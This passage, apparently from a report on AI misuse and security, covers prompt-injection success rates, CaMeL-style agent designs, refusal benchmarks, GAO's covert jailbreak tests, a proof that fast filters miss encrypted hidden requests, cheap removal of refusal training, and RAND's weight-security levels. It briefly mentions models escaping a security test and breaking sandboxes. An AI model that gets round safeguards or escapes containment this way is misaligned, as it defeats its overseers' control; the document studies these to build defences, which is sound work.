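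Newer models, at least Anthropic's, do better still. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts. Against the best model from any other company, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 16.5% of cases. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this kind of test.

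A rate of 0.2% is very good for one user but less reassuring for a popular service. If 10,000 agents read a planted page that worked as well as the average attack in that test, about 20 would follow its instructions. Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic test of an agent that operates a computer through its screen, the success rate without added safeguards rose from 17.8% on a single attempt to 78.6% within 200.

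Combining several defences lowers the attackers' success rate further. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios when Opus 5 had two added safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. But 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2% of such scenarios, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in 129.

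### Limiting what an agent can do

Some developers accept that hostile text will occasionally fool a model and design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. David C recommends a rule, which he credits to an online discussion, that when a model reads material from someone, it should have no more power than that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers should therefore not be able to do anything the owner wouldn't let a stranger do.

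CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a more flexible design. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. If the woman from the earlier example used it to send her brother the museum's opening hours, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The first model reads her request, but not the web page, and writes a short program. The program fetches the page, extracts the opening hours and emails them to her brother.
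2. The interpreter starts to run the program and fetches the page.
3. The second model reads the page and returns the opening hours in a fixed format, such as two times of day. It has no tools, so it cannot send an email or open another page.
4. The interpreter stores the hours with a label that records where they came from and who may see them.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which is ordinary code. The address came from the woman and the hours are public, so it sends the message.

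Only the second model reads the prankster's line, and it can return only two times of day, so it can't pass on the request to write like a pirate. A hostile page could still supply the wrong hours, and her brother might find the museum closed, but the page could not add a step to the program or change who receives the email.

The labels matter when an address comes from an untrusted source. If the woman had asked the agent to find her brother's address on a public message board, someone could have posted a false one. The program would be the one she wanted, but it would send her message to a stranger. CaMeL's policy can block private information from being sent to an address labeled as untrusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an ordinary sandbox that permits email cannot make this distinction, so an attacker could still use a plausible-looking email to send out sensitive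 data.

Cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker, because the guarantee holds even if neither model recognises the attack. The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies, which are ordinary code that engineers can test or verify, like the small component that protected DARPA's helicopter from its own camera. But someone has to write the policies, and an attacker may find an action that the policies should have forbidden.

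CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. Nikolaou and colleagues extended the design to check the whole program before it starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, diagrams every route through the program and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". It returns any such route to the first model, which can correct the program. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program because some of the routes it considers could never occur.

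These designs make agents less useful, because the first model has to plan without seeing what the agent will read. It can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on the to-do list in my inbox", since the design hides the list from it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will miss genuine approvals, but one that believes them will pay anyone who invents an approval.

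There is an informal argument that no fixed rule can stop an AI agent from obeying malicious requests without also making it refuse some legitimate ones. For any action that is sometimes appropriate, an attacker can describe circumstances that would make it appropriate. This is a convincing argument against relying on an email alone as proof that a payment was approved, but the agent could look up the approval in the company's own records, where a stranger can't write. Some legitimate requests would then have to wait for a person or a second source. That delay seems reasonable for a payment, though it would be irritating for a restaurant booking.

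An AI company faces the same choice about its own agents, which read outside code and web pages while working inside the company's network. A coding agent rarely needs access to the weights of the company's best model. Without that access, hostile text cannot make the agent copy the weights unless the agent also gets around the software that enforces the restriction, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their security test in July 2026.

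## Can safeguards keep terrorists from misusing a model they can already reach?

A terrorist who wants a leading model's help can open an account and ask, as Boko Haram's specialist units and the engineers in Yemen did. Defences against hackers don't prevent this because it doesn't require a break-in. The company has to turn away the few customers who are terrorists while serving all the others, and a question about fertiliser may come from either group.

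To prevent misuse, AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with separate programs, monitor accounts, check customers' identities, and reserve the riskiest abilities for customers they trust.

### Teaching a model to refuse

In refusal training, developers show a model many dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the information it learned in place. A model that declines to explain how to make an explosive still contains the relevant chemistry, and a jailbreak may extract it.

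*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports how often AI models refuse requests to help with terrorism. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet. Its testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them on 27 models, which produced nearly 2,500 responses. They asked each question once, without a jailbreak or follow-up. The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

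The testers also varied the reason they gave for the same technical request. Models complied 17% of the time when the user admitted to a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. Hadley explains that models are trained both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious people, and that the claim brings these two aims into conflict. When a safeguard depends this heavily on the stated purpose, terrorists can weaken it by lying.

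Refusals also varied by subject. Models declined about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Hadley suspects that developers prepared for the questions they expected. Tech Against Terrorism similarly complains that governments' reviews of new models concentrate on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

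These averages don't describe the best-known chatbots, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and two had been stripped of their safety training. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving out those two would raise the share of full refusals to about 61%. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, did best. A separate study of ten chatbots found an even wider spread, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted would-be attackers in every response and Meta AI in 97% of them, while Claude actively discouraged violence 76% of the time. Meta said it had since taken steps to fix the problem.

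More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. He attributes improvements in resistance to developers' work on safeguards.

### Screening the conversation

Companies also use classifiers to judge whether a conversation is dangerous and to stop the answer partway through if it is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version judged the question and the answer separately, and attackers got past it by disguising both so that neither looked dangerous alone. The new version reads the answer together with the question.

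Running a large classifier on every conversation would take a lot of computing power, so the system starts with a probe. Like the simple cat classifier, the probe is a weighted sum, here of numbers that Claude has already produced while writing its answer. A high total means that the conversation is probably dangerous. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide. The whole process takes about 3.5% of the computing power that the earlier classifiers needed.

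Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anyone. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first classifiers of this kind. Some of the requests it would have refused may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals was at most 0.05%. Scientists would probably face a disproportionate share of false refusals, since the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did.

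Anthropic also paid people to attack the system by looking for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions. Only one worked on more than five, and it took 30 hours to find.

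Disguising a request can make the model's answers worse, even when the disguise gets past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues used two of the older techniques to disguise questions from a difficult science test, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also attacks models to test their safeguards. It has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested, but they have become harder to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who works at AISI, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in that period. The time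 still depended on the subject. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

Needing seven hours of expert work to jailbreak a model would stop most lone sympathisers, but perhaps not an organised group that trains people to write requests. The seven-hour figure may also overstate the work, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

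In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 model prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that when the model returned in July, a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against one known attack, but defences against prompt injection also did well on known attacks and then failed against adapted ones.

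False refusals are a bigger problem in subjects where most people have good reasons for asking. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and a weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards just as robust, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

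### A mathematical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. Filters normally have to be faster, because one that needed as much computation as the model would be very expensive to run. Developers would also have to work out how to make such a filter safe.

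The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2, then squares the number, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, ten times in a row. The answer is 16. Each step uses the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. But the puzzle's maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and a theorem lets the maker replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 40. That remainder is 24, and 2²⁴ divided by 55 also leaves 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, the maker still needs only a moment, but nobody else knows a way to avoid the billion steps.

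The argument then goes as follows:

1. An attacker makes a puzzle and uses its answer as the key to encrypt a forbidden request.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. Programs that generate text choose each word partly at random, so the attacker puts the encrypted material in place of the random numbers.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the answer, it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it has to let both through or block both.
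4. The model has more time. It recovers the hidden material, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

No ordinary chatbot would carry out the last step. Ball and colleagues built a model that does, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that filters cannot protect every possible model, but not that they must fail for Claude or ChatGPT. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, that innocent prompts vary widely, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

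Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. They also show that even much slower filters fail if the model shares a secret with the attacker, as a model with a backdoor might.

Another of their theorems covers filters that check the model's answers, in cases where harm is very hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. Instructions for a weapon are usually easier to recognise, because a person has to be able to follow them.

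One paper concludes that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety. Anthropic's probe is partly inside, since it reads numbers the model produces as it works. If a model decrypted a hidden request, the probe might detect it then, and the paper's theorem about prompts doesn't rule this out.

### Accounts, identities and restricted access

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time will miss a project spread over many, as the engineers in Yemen did with theirs. Account monitoring looks for patterns in everything a customer does. But terrorists are extremely rare. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve terrorists, and flags 0.05% of them all. Its staff would have 50,000 conversations to review each day, and even if those included all 100 involving terrorists, the other 99.8% would be false alarms.

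People also have to act on what they find. In one shooting, the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not do so, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

If the company bans the account, the user can open another, as Boko Haram's members did. Identity checks make this harder because each new account requires another real person's identity or a convincing forgery. They wouldn't stop a supporter with a clean record and a valid passport, and they require every other customer to give up some privacy.

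Companies can apply stricter checks to only their models' most dangerous abilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for hacking and biology, and organisations have to apply to use it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos without applying through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without direct access to the model.

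Restricted access is probably the strongest of these safeguards against a terrorist group, because people who cannot use the model cannot trick it with disguised questions. But it depends on the security of every approved organisation. A criminal who stole an organisation's login, as suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole other companies' credentials, could use the model in that organisation's name. The restriction also loses its value once a similarly capable model is available elsewhere.

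### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing, deleting information or suspending an account. But the investigators got around them with common techniques and obtained a usable plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

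GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable, though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match the event it was supposed to coincide with. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

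Account monitoring did little to interrupt the tests. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the investigators used paid American accounts, which Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, said it treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. Boko Haram's units also had paid subscriptions, so payment is weak evidence of a user's intentions.

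According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not show which platform was safest. GAO assessed whether the information would help someone plan an attack, which is a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed. Its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to write the plans, so OpenAI asked for a clearer account of which details had come from ChatGPT.

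All four companies said that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. The investigators had used the ordinary consumer models of that spring, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that broke its policies. When OpenAI repeated the requests with its newer GPT-6 Astra model, the model refused those that had led to the three violations and was generally more cautious with the rest. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results.

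An attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the useful answers, so three bad responses out of 325 can be enough, even though a failure rate below 1% would be excellent on a benchmark. The investigators got what they wanted even though, according to Kevin Walsh of GAO, one company had found that more than 300 of the prompts led to harmless answers, refusals and redirections to something safer in roughly equal numbers.

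Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO never compared the chatbots with an ordinary web search. Without a comparison, nobody can measure uplift, which is how much the AI adds to what a person could do without it. GAO wrote that the information wasn't new but that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. But GAO didn't time anyone doing the same work without AI, so the weeks or months are an estimate. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside its investigation's scope.

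Tech Against Terrorism did make such a comparison. Its testers had an AI agent search the web for the same information, then graded how much each model's response added. Around a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond the search results. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is better evidence of uplift than GAO's, though it comes mostly from open-weight models. One answer is also a fairly low threshold, since each model gave about 90 responses on average.

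Hadley adds that a chatbot might provide uplift over a long conversation, without any single decisive answer, by correcting small mistakes, taking the plan seriously and helping someone overcome their hesitation. If he is right, chatbots could help attackers with the panic and doubt that often make attacks fail, which sceptics think chatbots can't do. Neither his benchmark nor GAO's tests measured this effect.

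### Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a model's weights can run it without classifiers, account monitoring or identity checks. Refusal training comes with the weights, but people can remove it by training the model further or editing the weights. Hadley cites researchers who spent less than $200 on further training and cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. In his benchmark, the two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other things and is harder with larger models, but researchers have done it with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

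A group that can download a good enough model has no reason to steal a better one. For most of what Boko Haram's members asked about, a free model may well be good enough. The gap between free models and the best ones matters more in hacking. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards, which nobody had yet tried to remove, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

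K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. Hadley considers this a weak barrier, because someone could run a copy stripped of its safeguards in a permissive country and sell access to it over the internet.

Analysts disagreed in 2026 about how much this matters. Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues, like CSIS, expected AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, because terrorists prefer cheap, simple technology. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap and simple, and that no company can watch it or cut off access. His argument is convincing for small models that run on a laptop, but to run the largest ones, a group would need expensive hardware or a hosting company,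 which might notice what its customer was doing.

Hadley acknowledges that open-weight models also have large benefits. Hospitals and governments can run them without sending private data to a foreign company, and countries with no leading AI lab can have capable systems under their own laws. Open-weight models could also help volunteers who maintain free software and lack access to the best closed models. Hadley therefore doesn't want to ban open release. He wants developers to first try to strip the safeguards from their own models and publish the results, and to limit or cancel the release if a very capable model fails the test. He knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release, although he thinks a competent team could do one in a few weeks.

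There is a strong case for testing a model before publishing it, because publication is permanent. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a classifier when the US government objected, but Moonshot cannot recall K3 now that it has been published. A new release adds little danger if existing free models can already do the same things, so the tests matter most for models that would be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability.

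Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that someone who removes its refusals gains less. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still much better at hacking, presumably because a model that is good at programming can do a lot of hacking without being trained on it.

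The method may work better in subjects where general skill can't so easily replace specific facts. AISI tested it on open-weight protein models and found that it removed the dangerous abilities without much harm to the others. But further training might undo its effect, since anyone with the weights and the missing material can try to teach that material to the model.

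## Which defences make it harder to steal or sabotage a powerful model?

A company can add a classifier to its model or close a terrorist's account only while it controls the weights, so preventing misuse also requires preventing theft. No single measure can prevent theft, because attackers can reach the weights through software, buildings and people. A bribed administrator, for example, can steal the model from a lab with excellent encryption. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

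### Five levels of security

RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand the attacker class with the same number, and it includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main measures it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Two-step logins, regular updates, commercial security products, a log of who opens sensitive files | Slight: an extra login step and some basic training |
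| SL2 | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, guarded data centres, outside reviews | Modest: nobody keeps the weights on a laptop, and remote work has strict rules |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | A narrow interface to the weights, approval by more than one person, monitoring for insiders, expert attack tests, two independent layers of defence | Noticeable: researchers need permission for sensitive work and know that others are watching it |
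| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, audited hardware, four layers | Heavy: many devices and programs are banned, and preventing leaks comes before other goals |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone near the weights, eight layers | Severe: security comes before keeping a service running |

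SL3 matters most for terrorism because it is meant to stop a class of attackers that includes well-resourced terrorist groups. SL2 may not stop even a much weaker group if it has a sympathiser inside the company. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

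The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from leading AI labs. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker far more capable than any terrorist group, a state operation of about 1,000 experts, but many of the draft's measures are stricter versions of what a lab would need at SL3.

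### Fewer copies and a narrower way in

A thief needs only the worst-protected copy of a model. If a lab has 20 copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is about 18%, compared with about 2% for two copies. RAND therefore wants labs to keep the weights on a small number of monitored servers. In May 2025, some researchers still had weights on their own computers and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres (Thiergart, 2025).

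Deciding how many people should have access is harder. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless this number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A narrow interface makes the choice easier because it lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. For example, a researcher might be able to request a model's score on a test but have no command that returns the weights. The code behind the interface should be short and use as little outside software as possible, which also makes it a good candidate for formal verification.

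Even a narrow interface can leak a model's weights if someone combines permitted requests. Suppose researchers are allowed to ask for the average of any group of 100 or more weights, because an average seems to reveal little. An insider asks for the average of weights 1 to 100, which is 0.20, and then of weights 1 to 101, which is 0.21. Weight 101 must be 101 × 0.21 − 100 × 0.20, or 1.21. Copying a whole model this way would take an enormous number of requests, which somebody should notice, but a cleverer combination of requests might need fewer.

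Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent combinations of operations that leak the weights. One possible remedy is a chip that accepts operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak the weights, individually or together.

The draft also requires an air gap, meaning the network has no connection to any outside network. Within the isolated network, the lab would keep its most dangerous models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Nobody could write and run code interactively in an enclave, and programs would have to pass tests and get approval before running there. Researchers, and the AI models that help them, could experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network, where no machine holds the dangerous models' weights.

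An air gap removes the direct route from the internet, so a foreign group could no longer get in with a stolen password alone. Malicious software can still cross the gap on a USB stick, so RAND adds routine device inspections at SL5.

A company that sells access to its best model cannot isolate it this way, because customers' messages have to get in and the answers have to get out. RAND exempts models in public use from complete isolation and says protecting them at SL5 needs more research. Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a model could answer requests at all at SL5. She and her colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, so their strictest measures would suit an unreleased model better than a popular chatbot.

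### Two people for every dangerous step

A lab can require two people to approve any operation that could expose the weights. The strongest version splits the encryption key so that neither person can act alone. For example, if the key is 7301, one employee could hold a random number, 9458, and another could hold 7843. The two numbers add up to 17301, whose last four digits are the key. Someone with only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key, because every four-digit key is still equally likely.

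Splitting the key protects against an employee who has been bribed, threatened or deceived, and against a hacker who has stolen one person's login. It fails if both people collude, or if one of them approves every request without reading it. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

Vetting is meant to keep dangerous people out of these roles. The draft sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access. People in the top two tiers are interviewed, as are their references. Only top-tier employees may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present. The entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. At SL4, RAND also recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity and checks on investors.

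Vetting might identify an applicant with known ties to a terrorist group, but it is much less likely to identify a loyal employee who later helps a stranger posing as a campaigner for slowing AI development. Two-person approval is a better defence against this, because the stranger would have to deceive two people.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's spies. Governments have intelligence that companies lack, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely employers can monitor staff. Government security clearances are not an easy substitute. Thiergart considers the American process too slow for the industry, and the industry relies heavily on engineers who are not US citizens.

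### Signed code, protected chips and trusted suppliers

An intruder who reaches a machine holding the weights will usually want to run a program on it. In the draft's enclaves, every accelerator would check the digital signature on any code and run only what the lab had approved. The same rule would cover firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its protections, because an attacker who could replace the firmware could switch those protections off.

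Signatures don't help if the approved code has a flaw, or if an attacker steals the signing key. In May 2026, OpenAI had to replace the certificates for its apps because intruders had reached the repositories where it kept them. A lab should therefore guard its signing keys about as carefully as its weights.

Confidential computing uses encryption in the hardware to protect the weights from whoever controls the rest of the computer. Many of RAND's experts independently named it as the next important step, although in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Researchers have since broken several versions of it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the isolation of the accelerator's memory depends on the main processor's protection. Attacks on the main processor, such as TEE.fail, are therefore especially worrying.

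One proposed defence is to use accelerators that decrypt data only internally and can block the host computer from accessing their memory. The chips should also detect physical tampering, and could respond by erasing their secrets. Designing these features takes years, so labs would have to persuade chip makers to add them long before the labs need the chips.

Attackers can also reach a lab through its suppliers. At SL3, the lab should hold suppliers to its own standard of security. RAND includes air-conditioning suppliers in this, and the thieves who robbed Target's customers got in through one. At SL5, the lab should develop software and hardware itself or buy only from extremely reliable sources. The draft adds X-ray inspection of critical parts and searches for counterfeits.

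Replacing a supplier's product with in-house software is not always safer. RAND advises companies at SL1 to use established security products, because writing their own would probably create more flaws than it removed. A free library that thousands of companies use may have had far more scrutiny than a small team's new replacement. In-house software makes sense for a lab that can replace the supplier's product with less code and check that code thoroughly.

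### Paying people to break in

The designers of a defence tend to test it against the attacks they already had in mind. RAND therefore requires outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, the lab should give an elite outside team a large budget and access to its designs and code, and let the team act as a disgruntled employee. At SL4, people and automated tools should try to steal the actual weights, and some testers should have experience with intelligence agencies.

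When a test attack succeeds, the lab learns of a route it can close. It learns less from a failed attack, because the testers have weeks and must obey the law, while a real attacker may have years and can threaten someone's family. The tests are still worth paying for, especially as a defence against terrorist groups, which are unlikely to be better hackers than the people a rich company can hire.

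### How fast can the weights leave?

A hardware limit on outgoing data could stop a theft even if nobody had noticed the intruder. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. At one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, copying them out takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At one megabit (a million bits) a second, it takes about 185 days. The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls a server can change its software settings.

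Thiergart and colleagues use such a limit as the last barrier around each enclave. It works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, which may not be true for a popular service. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes per token. The text alone needs 160 megabits a second, enough to carry out the weights in about 28 hours. Customers would notice if a thief took over all of this traffic. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of it would need about 116 days.

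A lab can reduce the data that has to leave the enclave, for example by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning inside it and sending out only the final answer. But a thief can also shrink the weights. Rounding each one from 16 bits to four cuts the model's size by three-quarters, and so cuts the time needed to send it out from 185 days to 46, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse.

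The defence is also weaker against a patient attacker. The draft assumes an attacker who can spend years on one operation, and the limit is not yet settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a rival state might find a model less useful after half a year. A terrorist group would care less about having the newest model, but it would find it harder than a state would to stay hidden in a lab's network for that long.

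The limit on output doesn't stop someone from sending out a short secret, such as an encryption key or a training method, or from carrying data out on a disk. The draft requires disks for large transfers between enclaves, though the data on them must be encrypted. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

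### Layers that fail together

Any of these measures can fail, so labs use several at once, which is called defence in depth. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number grows because a state may have dozens of zero-days and could use one or more on each layer.

Suppose an attacker must get past three layers of defence, and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single weakness disables all three, perhaps because the same administrator's account controls them. The share that gets through rises to about 2.1% (2% + 98% × 0.1%), roughly 21 times as high.

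Five more layers with the same shared weakness would bring this down only to about 2.0%. The lab would gain much more by making sure that no single account controls every layer. Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the links between buildings by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The devices could still fail together if both manufacturers had used the same faulty software library.

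Attackers can also try again. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are often less independent. For example, a hacker who sends the same exploit 100 times to a server patched against it will fail every time. But AI agents make it easy to try 100 different attacks.

Detection makes repeated attempts much less useful. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of exposing the attackers so completely that they have to give up. Their chance of ever succeeding is then only about 5%, however many attempts they had planned. This is a good reason to use measures that detect attacks without blocking them, such as the honeypots that RAND recommends at SL3. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake file of passwords, that no honest employee has any reason to open. Foreign hackers are less likely than a dishonest employee to give up once exposed,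 because they may be out of the police's reach and can return with new accounts.

### Protection against sabotage

RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, so a company could reach SL3 and still be badly prepared for a terrorist group that wanted to destroy its model. Many of the same measures also help against sabotage. Two-person approval can apply to deleting the weights as well as copying them, and an air gap keeps out someone who wants to wipe servers from abroad. SL3 also includes frequently comparing each machine with a known good configuration, which can reveal software tampering.

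Other measures against theft make sabotage easier. Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves an attacker fewer to destroy. At SL5, RAND recommends having no backup way to recover the encryption keys, since a thief might use it too. If a saboteur destroys the keys, the lab loses access to its own model. The paired encryption devices stop all traffic if either one fails, so a saboteur can cut the link by breaking one. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to provide spares.

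A sensible compromise is to keep an encrypted spare copy far away and split its key among several people at different sites, so that any few of them can recover the key together. A thief who took the spare would get only scrambled data, and a saboteur would have to destroy two buildings or reach enough of the key holders.

The draft's physical measures are mainly designed to stop people from getting in unnoticed. Its protected rooms have continuous walls, normally no windows, and shielding against radio signals. In the most exposed rooms, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes. These measures would make it harder for a spy to plant a device and might stop a small armed group. They would do less against a bomb outside the building or an attack on the power supply. The draft also leaves open how to separate the power and cooling of different protected rooms.

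Thiergart argues that states will have more reason to sabotage each other's AI as their models become equally good, since they will have less to gain from stealing. Sabotage was already the more plausible aim for terrorists. Labs that prepare for hostile states may therefore also be better protected against terrorists, provided they prepare for sabotage as well as theft.

### Where the leading companies stand

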